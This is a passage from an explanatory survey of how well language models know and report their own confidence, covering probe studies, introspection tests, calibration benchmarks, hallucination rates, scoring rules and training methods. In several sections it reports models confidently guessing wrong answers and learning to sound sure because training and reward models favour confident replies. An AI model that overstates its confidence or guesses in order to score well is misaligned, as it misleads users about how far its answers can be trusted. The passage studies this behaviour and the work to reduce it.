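Miao and Ungar conclude that the models hold the information and only fail to report it. The improvement in the table is weak evidence for that, because the better figures come from a probe trained with an answer key. The steered model only writes down the probe's estimate, which a program could display directly. The fact that the probe works at all is better evidence. But the probe reads the activations before the model answers, so it can't distinguish a good attempt at a question from a bad one, and it may mostly detect how hard the question is.

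### When the confidence figure is formed

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the more usual order, in which the model answers first and then states its confidence. They wanted to know whether the model computes its confidence when asked for it or before. Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions.

The model's stated confidence depended on its activations at the line break just after the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so a later request for confidence can't influence its activations there. The researchers copied the activations at this position from a question on which the model had low confidence into one on which it had high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Copying the activations one token later did not have this effect.

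They also blocked information from reaching the point where the model writes its confidence figure. Blocking information from the question and the answer changed the figure about 10% of the time, no more than a control did, while blocking information from the line break changed it about 21% of the time. The model therefore seems to form an estimate while it writes the answer, store it at the line break, and retrieve it when asked. The effects were partial, so other routes probably contribute.

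Word probabilities explained just 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Stated confidence therefore reflects more than how probable the words were. However, it was no better than word probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.71 versus 0.75).

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a more specific mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied "features", patterns of activation that go with a recognizable concept. One group of features is active by default and makes the model say it can't answer. Features for familiar names and topics suppress this group. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball, but it declined to answer for the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin. When the researchers switched on the features for familiar names, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

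This mechanism fails when the name is familiar but the fact is not. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Some of the features for familiar names were active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. They needed large changes to get such effects, which suggests they had found only part of the mechanism. In this case, the model's internal signal tracked whether it recognized the name, which is a poor guide to whether it knows what the person wrote.

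### Knowledge of itself or of the question?

Some questions are hard for almost every model. A probe could predict many of a model's right and wrong answers by detecting those questions, without any information about what that model knows. Philosophers use "privileged access" to mean knowledge of one's own mind that outsiders don't have. Researchers test for it in a language model by checking whether an outsider can predict the model's right and wrong answers equally well.

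*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a case in which a model can sometimes tell its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Another model that reads the same text can guess the setting just as accurately, so a correct guess is not by itself evidence of self-knowledge.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B to predict, from an MMLU question alone, whether it would answer correctly. Its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen 2.5 72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, was right 78.2% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence against self-knowledge. But Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have worked as well as either model. These two scores can't show whether Llama has information about itself that Qwen lacks.

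Their other results are stronger. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging whether Llama's answers were correct, probably because Qwen knew more of the correct answers. The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, on the combined past answers of eight models. It predicted each model's correctness better than a copy trained only on that model's answers, with an AUROC 0.041 higher on average. Most of what it learned must therefore apply to language models in general.

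Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found a reason why such tests could miss privileged knowledge. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. Across all questions, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so anything in one model's activations that predicts whether it will be right will usually predict the same for the other.

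The researchers therefore looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its success better than another model's, in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. On mathematics questions, they gave no advantage. The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones. This would make sense if the advantage came from recalling facts, since models differ in what they have memorized. The difficulty of a mathematics problem may depend more on the problem itself than on the model.

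The advantage is small. For Qwen 2.5 on TriviaQA, the reported differences imply an AUROC of about 0.59 from the model's own activations at the best layer, compared with 0.55 from the best outside model. Even the model's own activations did little better than chance (0.5) on these questions. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, gave similar results.

Another way to control for question difficulty is to compare two answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with Ouro, a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. Across different questions, simple features of the question predicted success about as well as the activations did. But the activations also held some information about which of two answers to the same question was correct. When the model had written 48 tokens without stating an answer, a probe of the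 activations predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier that read only the visible text.

Tests of whether models can describe or predict their own behavior have also had mixed results. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behavior did better than a second model trained on the same record. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the first model could have worked out what it would reply and then described that reply, which requires no monitoring of its own state. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behavior more than explanations from other model families did.

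*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found no such advantage in nine tests of behavior such as giving in to pressure. Even when models saw the exact test items, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behavior at only 0.24, compared with 0.28 when they were asked about AI agents in general. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives more direct evidence of access to internal states, because models could sometimes name a concept that researchers had inserted into their activations. None of these experiments tested whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

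A confidence display can be useful even if its figures come from outside the model. Xiao and colleagues trained a predictor on answers from eight models, using only the question, the answer and the name of the model that gave it. On Qwen3 32B, a larger model whose answers were not in the training data, the predictor's calibration error was 2.9 points, compared with 7.3 for Qwen's own P(True). The predictor did worse on new sets of questions until the researchers recalibrated it with 5% of the new data. A company with enough graded answers could use the same approach for a chatbot whose probabilities and activations it can't see.

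## How accurate is the confidence that language models state?

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask for one. This requires no access to the model's probabilities or activations, so it works with any chatbot. ffrench-Constant and colleagues, for example, end each multiple-choice question by asking for an answer and a whole number from 0 to 100. They explain in the prompt that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip, and 25 a random guess among the four options.

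Michael and colleagues have the model reason briefly, give its answer, and then state a probability for every option. They tell it that the probabilities should add up to 100%, and rescale them when they don't, which prevents totals like Watson's. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the researchers ask for the model's confidence in a separate step. They show it the question and its earlier answer, and it picks one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a range of 10 percentage points.

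Small changes of wording seem to matter little for strong models. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two ways of asking GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a confidence figure between 0 and 1, using 100 questions. The two sets of figures correlated at 0.84 to 0.88, though one wording could still have given consistently higher figures. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tried the words "probability", "confidence" and "certainty" with several number scales, and found that larger models' figures varied less across these prompts.

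Because a model writes from left to right, its confidence number can depend on the answer and any reasoning only if it comes after them. If the number comes first, it can only be a forecast of how well the model will do.

Reasoning first also makes the probability a model gives its answer a poor measure of confidence. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, it will give the letter C a very high probability, however poor the reasoning was. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare stated confidence with these probabilities, but concluded that the comparison was unfair for this reason. Stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated than the probabilities in the three models they could check, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1.

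### Favorite numbers

When language models state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, they use few of the available values. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models from the Llama 4 and Qwen3 families on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies.

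Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions. It was right on 79% of those and 78% of all the questions, so a reader would have learned almost nothing from seeing 100. Dai and Wang also report an AUROC of 0.79 for this model, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95, and it was right on 85% of the questions where it did.

Models' confidence figures were slightly more informative on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang measured how much of the available information about right and wrong answers the figures captured, with 1 as the ideal. On the coarser scale, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89, and all the other models improved too. A scale from 0 to 5 gave the worst results on average. But the measure sorts figures into high and low at a fixed cutoff of 90% or 95%, so part of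 the gain from the 0–20 scale may depend on where a model's most common figures fall relative to the cutoff on each scale.

The researchers also tried a scale from 60 to 100, with 60 defined as no confidence at all. A model halfway between no confidence and certainty should state 80 on this scale. The models kept giving figures near the top, as they had on the ordinary scale. This suggests that they were partly repeating numbers that usually accompany confident answers, rather than adjusting to the new scale.

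### Confidence in their own answers

A model assigns higher confidence to the same answer when the conversation presents it as the model's own than when it comes from the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found this gap with P(True), as the previous section described, and found larger gaps when the model had to state its confidence.

They asked in three ways how likely an answer was to be correct: through the probability of the word "true", as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to evenly spaced numbers. The table shows how many percentage points higher these estimates were when the answer was presented as the model's own. The six open models are from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and all figures are for MMLU questions.

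| Way of asking | Confidence, six open models | Calibration error, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 17.9 | 11.2 |
| Seven phrases | 26.8 | 26.1 | 22.2 |

The averages hide large differences between models. With percentages, the gap was 35 points for Qwen3 30B but only 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B.

The researchers also added up each model's figures for the four options of a question, which should total no more than 100% because the options are competing answers. The average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the way of asking, when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

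This experiment probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary use. Three-quarters of the answers attributed to the model were wrong, and many were ones it would not have chosen. Normally, a model's choice of an answer is evidence that the answer is right. A model that gets 80% of questions right should be about 80% confident in its own answers on average, but it has no reason to be that confident in an option someone else picked without regard to whether it was right. Because only one option in four was correct, almost anything that lowers high confidence will also reduce the calibration error.

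The gap also appears when the answer options aren't listed. When confidence was stated as a percentage, the gap averaged 10.1 points on school mathematics problems, 8.0 on TruthfulQA and 16.5 on MMLU questions without options. Some of it may come from wording, because the researchers asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. They advise presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence figure.

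### Too sure on hard tests, not sure enough on easy ones

In May 2026, Michael and colleagues published a broader check of stated confidence. It covered eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. They preregistered their plan of analysis, publishing it before they collected the data, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

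Average confidence was 88%, and 79% of the answers were right. (Averaging the detailed results over all the questions gives lower levels, about 81% and 72%, but the same gap of 9 points.) The gap varied greatly from test to test, as these averages over the eleven models show:

| Test | Average confidence | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SciQ, science questions | 91% | 96% |
| SAT reading passages | 82% | 94% |
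| BoolQ, true-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
| LSAT logic puzzles | 84% | 59% |
| LifeEval, estimates of age at death | 61% | 53% |
| HaluEval, judging answers supplied by the researchers | 69% | 52% |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest tests and overconfident on the others. Psychologists have known of the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

What counts as hard depends on the model. On the LSAT puzzles, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time and averaged 86% confidence. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was right 42% of the time, with 81% confidence. OpenAI's o3 was right on 97% of the same puzzles and averaged 82%. The three models had nearly the same confidence, although one of them got almost everything right and the others got most of it wrong. (Only 86 of the 230 puzzles count here, because the researchers kept only those on which every model gave a usable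 reply.)

HaluEval may exaggerate the models' overconfidence for a different reason. The researchers supplied the answers, about half of them false, but told each model that the answers were its own. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96% confidence in these answers, while o3 averaged 54%. Sanz-Guerrero's results suggest that the figures would have been lower if the prompt had attributed the answers to someone else.

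A system can show the hard-easy effect without being overconfident overall, if it can't tell which questions are hard. The imaginary system that showed 80% on every history and science question was calibrated overall, but 15 points underconfident on history and 15 points overconfident on science. If it could partly detect the difficulty, it might show 85% on history and 75% on science, which would reduce each error to 10 points.

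Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Any estimate that follows the truth imperfectly tends to be too high where the truth is low and too low where it is high. The 9-point average therefore depends on the mix of tests as much as on the models. With more science questions and fewer logic puzzles, the same models would have looked less overconfident.

### Telling the model how hard the question is

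On most tests, a model has to work out which questions are hard. LifeEval, which asks for a person's age at death, removes much of that uncertainty by stating the margin of error in the question.

The models adjusted their confidence too little for the margin. With a margin of 1 year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance, based on life tables, was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% when the true chance was 92.0%.

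Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models. Their average calibration error was 3.7 percentage points, compared with 15.0 for chat models. The chat models' estimates were right almost as often, at 52.8% of the time compared with 54.2% for the reasoning models. The best possible estimates would have been right 56.8% of the time. Average confidence was 53.5% for the reasoning models and 66.5% for the chat models, so nearly all the difference in calibration came from the confidence they stated.

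Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model from 2024, was the extreme case. Its confidence averaged 80% and barely changed with difficulty, so each extra point of difficulty added about one point of overconfidence. For DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, each extra point added only about 0.05 points.

Some models may have done well because they remembered the official life tables. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to search the models' written reasoning for specific figures from the tables. It found strong evidence of them in about half of o3's replies and 71% of those from DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Recalling a table is a legitimate way to answer, but it doesn't show that a model has good judgment on questions that have no table.

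Claude Sonnet 3.7 is therefore the more informative case, because only one of its 751 replies showed strong evidence of using the tables. Its calibration error was still just 4.0 points. GPT-4o, whose replies showed no strong evidence of using them, had an error of 8.5 points. Reasoning may explain the difference, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the study did not compare one model with and without reasoning.

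### Two hundred private questions

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested somewhat newer models in July 2026. Their ConfidenceBench has 200 multiple-choice questions that they wrote themselves and keep private, so that models can't have learned the answers in training. A quarter are about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter are calculations, and a third group asks for particular words from well-known books. The rest are practically unknowable, such as the color of a kiosk on a certain street corner in Madrid on a certain day.

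Fifteen models answered every question three times, and the table gives results for seven of them. The last column shows the Brier score (lower is better) that each model would have got by stating its overall success rate as its confidence on every question. This baseline separates the value of the confidence figures from the value of knowing more answers.

| Model | Share right | Brier score | Score with a constant figure |
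| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Five models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the last four in the table, scored worse than the 0.1875 of a random guesser who always states 25%. This comparison makes Claude Opus 4.1 look worse than it was, because it answered far more questions correctly than a guesser would, and its stated confidence scored better than a constant 67% would have. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence scored no better than a constant 69%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident and would have scored much better by always stating 55%.

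The researchers stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. The Brier scores alone support this only weakly, because Claude Opus 4.6 came first by less than 0.001, and both models' scores varied far more than that from run to run. Other measures support it better. Opus had an expected calibration error of 6.9 points, compared with Gemini's 8.6, and its stated confidence improved on a constant confidence figure by about twice as much as Gemini's did.

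Calibration improved quickly within the Claude family. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the share of right answers rose only from 74.5% to 76.0%, but the calibration error fell from 14.1 to 6.9 points. However, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both models from Google's previous generation, although it is a smaller and cheaper kind of model than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence but were right considerably more often than that. They may have been able to rule out some options. The prompt may also have led them to state 25%, since it gives 25 as the number for a random guess.

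The human baseline was a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer got 70.5% right and had a Brier score of 0.105, almost equal to the scores of the two best models. One person's result can't show how people in general would compare with the models.

### What the newest models do when they don't know

These studies cover models only up to early 2026. AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, covers later ones. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have abstained, without having the model state a confidence figure.

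The current version has 3,000 questions without answer options, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstaining doesn't change it. As with an ordinary *Jeopardy!* clue, a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, so the best confidence threshold for answering is again 50%.

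When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models, led by Claude Opus 4.1, scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. By June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured a score of 40 for Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows Claude Fable 5.2 now leading with 67, even though the firm lowered most models' scores in October by removing questions that had become too easy.

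A higher score can come from knowing more or from guessing less, so the firm also reports what it calls the hallucination rate. This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right. The remainder are abstentions and partly right answers. For three Claude models, the published figures imply these results per 100 questions:

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
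| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65.4 | 22.0 | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67.2 | 23.8 | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79 | 12 | About 57% |

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and had the same net score as Fable 5, because it got 1.8 more questions right but also 1.8 more wrong (see table). Fable 5.2 gave far fewer wrong answers in total, but on the questions it didn't get right, it still gave a wrong answer more than half the time.

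OpenAI's models changed more abruptly. GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92%, so it almost never abstained when it lacked the answer. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy also rose by 4 points, so the improvement did not come from declining questions that Sol could answer.

Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, reported in November that Gemini 4 Carbon was the model least likely to hallucinate. Its hallucination rate on the current version is 4%, the same as that of Argon, another Gemini 4 model. When Gemini 4 Carbon doesn't get a question right, it almost always abstains or gives a partly right answer.

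A system that refused every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate alone does not show that a model is good. On the original version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score is below the 64 to 67 that Fable 5.2 reaches at its highest settings. Because Gemini 4 Carbon gives so few wrong answers, that score means it gets at most about two-thirds of the questions right, compared with 79% for Fable 5.2.

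Which model is preferable depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. A cautious model that got 60 of 100 questions right and had Gemini's 4% rate would give 1.6 wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, Fable 5.2 scores higher, by 67 to about 58. If a wrong answer loses twice as many, the cautious model scores higher, by about 57 to 55.

Abstention also gives a user less information than a confidence figure would. Fable 5.2 is right on about 87% of the questions it chooses to answer on this test, so a user who knows nothing else can reasonably give any one of those answers an 87% chance of being right. The model may be nearly certain of some answers and barely confident enough to give others, but the user can't tell which are which from the answers alone.

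## Why do language models guess, and can training make them report doubt?

A language model that lacks a fact will often supply a plausible guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

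Their explanation begins with pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Models learn spelling well because its patterns recur constantly, but they can't work out a birthday they haven't seen, because birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many others are missing altogether.

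Calibration doesn't prevent these errors. A calibrated model that hasn't learned a person's birthday spreads its probability over the whole year, then outputs one date when it has to answer. It may have given that date a probability of 1 in 365, but the reader sees only the date.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or an abstention. The confidence threshold for answering is then zero, as in Final Jeopardy, so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine used this kind of scoring. The tenth, WildBench, rates replies from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply containing false statements.

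OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the problem using the results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns below show what the same answers would score per 100 questions if 1 or 3 points were deducted for each error.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
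| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

### Announcing the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each test question to answer only if the model's confidence is above a stated target t, such as 75%. The model earns 1 point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", and it loses t/(1 − t) points for an error. The rule for when to answer is the same as the earlier one, except that the tester chooses the threshold and calculates the penalty from it.

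At t = 75%, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with confidence c then expects to score

c − 3(1 − c) = 4c − 3

which is positive only if c is above 75%. Answering at 80% confidence gains 0.2 points on average, and answering at 70% loses 0.2. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.) A target of 90% means a penalty of 9, and a target of zero gives ordinary scoring.

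Exams for people have long deducted points for errors. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should include the penalty, and that developers should build this into the tests they already compete on instead of creating separate ones. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses often does better when the penalty is low, and one that guesses rarely does better when it is high. If the question includes the penalty, one model can do best in both cases by adjusting how often it guesses.

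Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. To reduce guessing, they had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. When the questions didn't mention scoring, this method lowered the accuracy of all four models. GPT-5 fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the questions announced a penalty of 1 point, the method raised all four models' scores, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question.

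Announcing the penalty also helped by itself. GPT-5 scored 0.18 when told the penalty, whereas its ordinary answers, given without any mention of one, would have scored only 0.05 under the same rule. With this warning, the models guessed less, but still far too often. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the extra check, so they would have done better by never answering.

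Kalai and colleagues also report that their method helps when errors aren't penalized. But in that case they used a different version that picks the better of two answers and never abstains, so the result doesn't show that abstaining can help under ordinary scoring.

The experiment shows which behavior each scoring rule favors, but not how much leaderboards have influenced developers. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* attributes guessing mainly to an earlier stage of training that rewards lucky guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones, and says companies reduced the guessing afterwards. This fits the first half of Kalai's account but gives the tests a smaller role in causing the guessing.

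Kalai and colleagues concede that people seldom state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a chatbot something, so a model could do well on their tests and still guess in ordinary use. According to Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield expects users to abandon a chatbot that declines even 30% of their questions. Xing adds that estimating uncertainty could require much more computing. The objection about losing users applies mainly to refusals, since a chatbot could instead give its best answer with a low confidence figure, as Watson's panel did.

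Adoption of scoring that penalizes wrong answers has been partial. AA-Omniscience, which uses it, appeared two months after the 2025 paper, but overall rankings can still favor a model that guesses. Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 57, even though GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86% and Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 36%. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra has a much lower rate, which shows that a developer can greatly reduce guessing from one model to another but not that test scoring was the reason.

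### What training on preferences does to calibration

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included an early sign that further training can damage a model's calibration. The pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated, but they were clearly worse after reinforcement learning, in which a model produces replies and learns to favor those that earn a higher reward.

Pretraining and training on human preferences reward different things. Pretraining uses the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so a model does best by giving each possible next word its true probability. In training on human preferences, people compare pairs of replies, a second program called a reward model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model rates highly.

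Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. In pretraining, a model does best by giving them those probabilities. If reinforcement learning then gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, a model that wrote A and B in those proportions would earn 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 points on average, while one that always wrote A would earn 0.6. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the probability of A toward 100%, so that probability no longer reflects how likely A is to be right.

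Training on people's preferences can make this worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite 2025 research that found reward models often give confident replies higher scores, whether or not the replies are correct. A language model trained to earn high scores from such a reward model learns to sound sure.

In their own tests, calibration error rose by an average of 15.8 points. Training accounted for 13.1 of those points, and laying the question out as a conversation accounted for the other 2.7. Gemma 3 4B had the largest increase, from 6.2 points to 42.1. These figures cover everything developers do between the base model and the chatbot, including training on example replies, so they don't show how much of the increase comes from preference training alone.

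### Rescaling the probabilities

Temperature scaling corrects a model's probabilities without retraining it. For each option i, a model calculates a raw score zᵢ, and then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number, T:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

where the sum is over all the options j. A value of T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a value below 1 moves them apart. To choose T, one takes a set of questions with known answers and finds the value that gives the best logarithmic score.

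Suppose four options have raw scores of 4, 2, 1 and 1. With T = 1, their probabilities are 81%, 11%, 4% and 4%. With T = 2, they are about 55%, 20%, 12% and 12%. The same option still ranks first, so the model's accuracy doesn't change.

The method also works on a single confidence figure, by dividing the total evidence (E in Watson's formula) by T. At T = 2, a confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1).

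A single number, T, can't correct every kind of error. When T is above 1, every stated confidence between 50% and 100% falls, even on easy questions where the model was already underconfident. The order of the confidences stays the same, so discrimination doesn't improve. A stated confidence of exactly 100% also stays at 100% for any T, which is a problem for models that state it often, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

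### Rewarding calibration

Developers usually train reasoning models by giving 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, the same scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticize in tests. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence too and subtract the Brier penalty:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81.

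If the answer has probability p of being right, the first term averages p. The Brier penalty averages (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as shown earlier. Subtracting gives

expected reward = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p, so honest reporting is best and earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An honestly reported 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and a 30% chance earns 0.09.

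The reward must include the point for a right answer because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The logarithmic score would cause a similar problem even with the extra point, because an honest answer at 60% confidence would score about −0.07 on average, less than the zero for a deliberate mistake at 0%. Damani and colleagues show that the method works with any proper score whose penalties stay within a suitable limit.

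This reward doesn't teach a model to abstain, because a guess with a 5% chance of being right still earns slightly more than zero if the model reports 5% confidence. The user sees that low confidence with the guess and can choose any threshold for accepting answers.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA. Each question normally requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one, both or neither of those paragraphs and mixed in irrelevant ones, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The model had to reason, answer, analyze its uncertainty in writing, and then state its confidence. For comparison, they trained the same model with the usual reward for right answers. They also tried adding a second model trained only to judge whether the first model's answers were right.

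| Method | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other tests: right | Six other tests: calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Usual reward plus a second model | 63.0% | 7 points | 53.9% | 24 points |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

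The model trained with the usual reward had a calibration error of 37 points on HotpotQA, equal to its percentage of wrong answers, and an AUROC of 0.50. It must have stated close to 100% confidence on almost every question. Its calibration error was lower than the base model's only because it answered more questions correctly.

The calibration reward almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. In a separate experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems, it reduced calibration error from 26 points to 10, and accuracy was 72.7% instead of 72.9%.

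Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the researchers told the trained model to skip the analysis, its error on HotpotQA rose from 3 points to 9, and its replies were less than half as long. Asking the model trained with the usual reward to write such an analysis lowered its error only from 37 points to 34.

Discrimination improved less than calibration. On HotpotQA, the trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, while the word probabilities of the model trained with the usual reward reached 0.72. Those probabilities had a calibration error of 36 points, though temperature scaling can reduce this kind of error. On the six other tests, the trained model's stated confidence had the higher AUROC, 0.68 against 0.60.

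### The Gemma experiment

Another approach is to ask a model the same question many times, measure how often it is right, and train it to state that figure in a single reply. Cacioli tried this in April 2026 with Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence had been almost useless. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each and was then trained on those questions. The target confidence was 5% for questions it got wrong all ten times and 95% for those it got right all ten times.

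Cacioli preregistered the plan, including a rule for when to stop. The plan was to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it false answers. This removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, including nearly all those with a target of 5%. Most of the remaining examples had a target of 95%, so the model could fit them by always stating 95%.

The plan failed. On 1,000 new trivia questions, the AUROC of the stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the preregistered rule, the project should have stopped there.

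Cacioli then put the excluded questions back and retrained the model. This time the AUROC reached 0.774, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of the model's word probabilities. As a control, Cacioli trained another copy with the same targets shuffled among the questions. Its AUROC was 0.501, so the improvement came from matching targets to questions, not just from practice at writing percentages.

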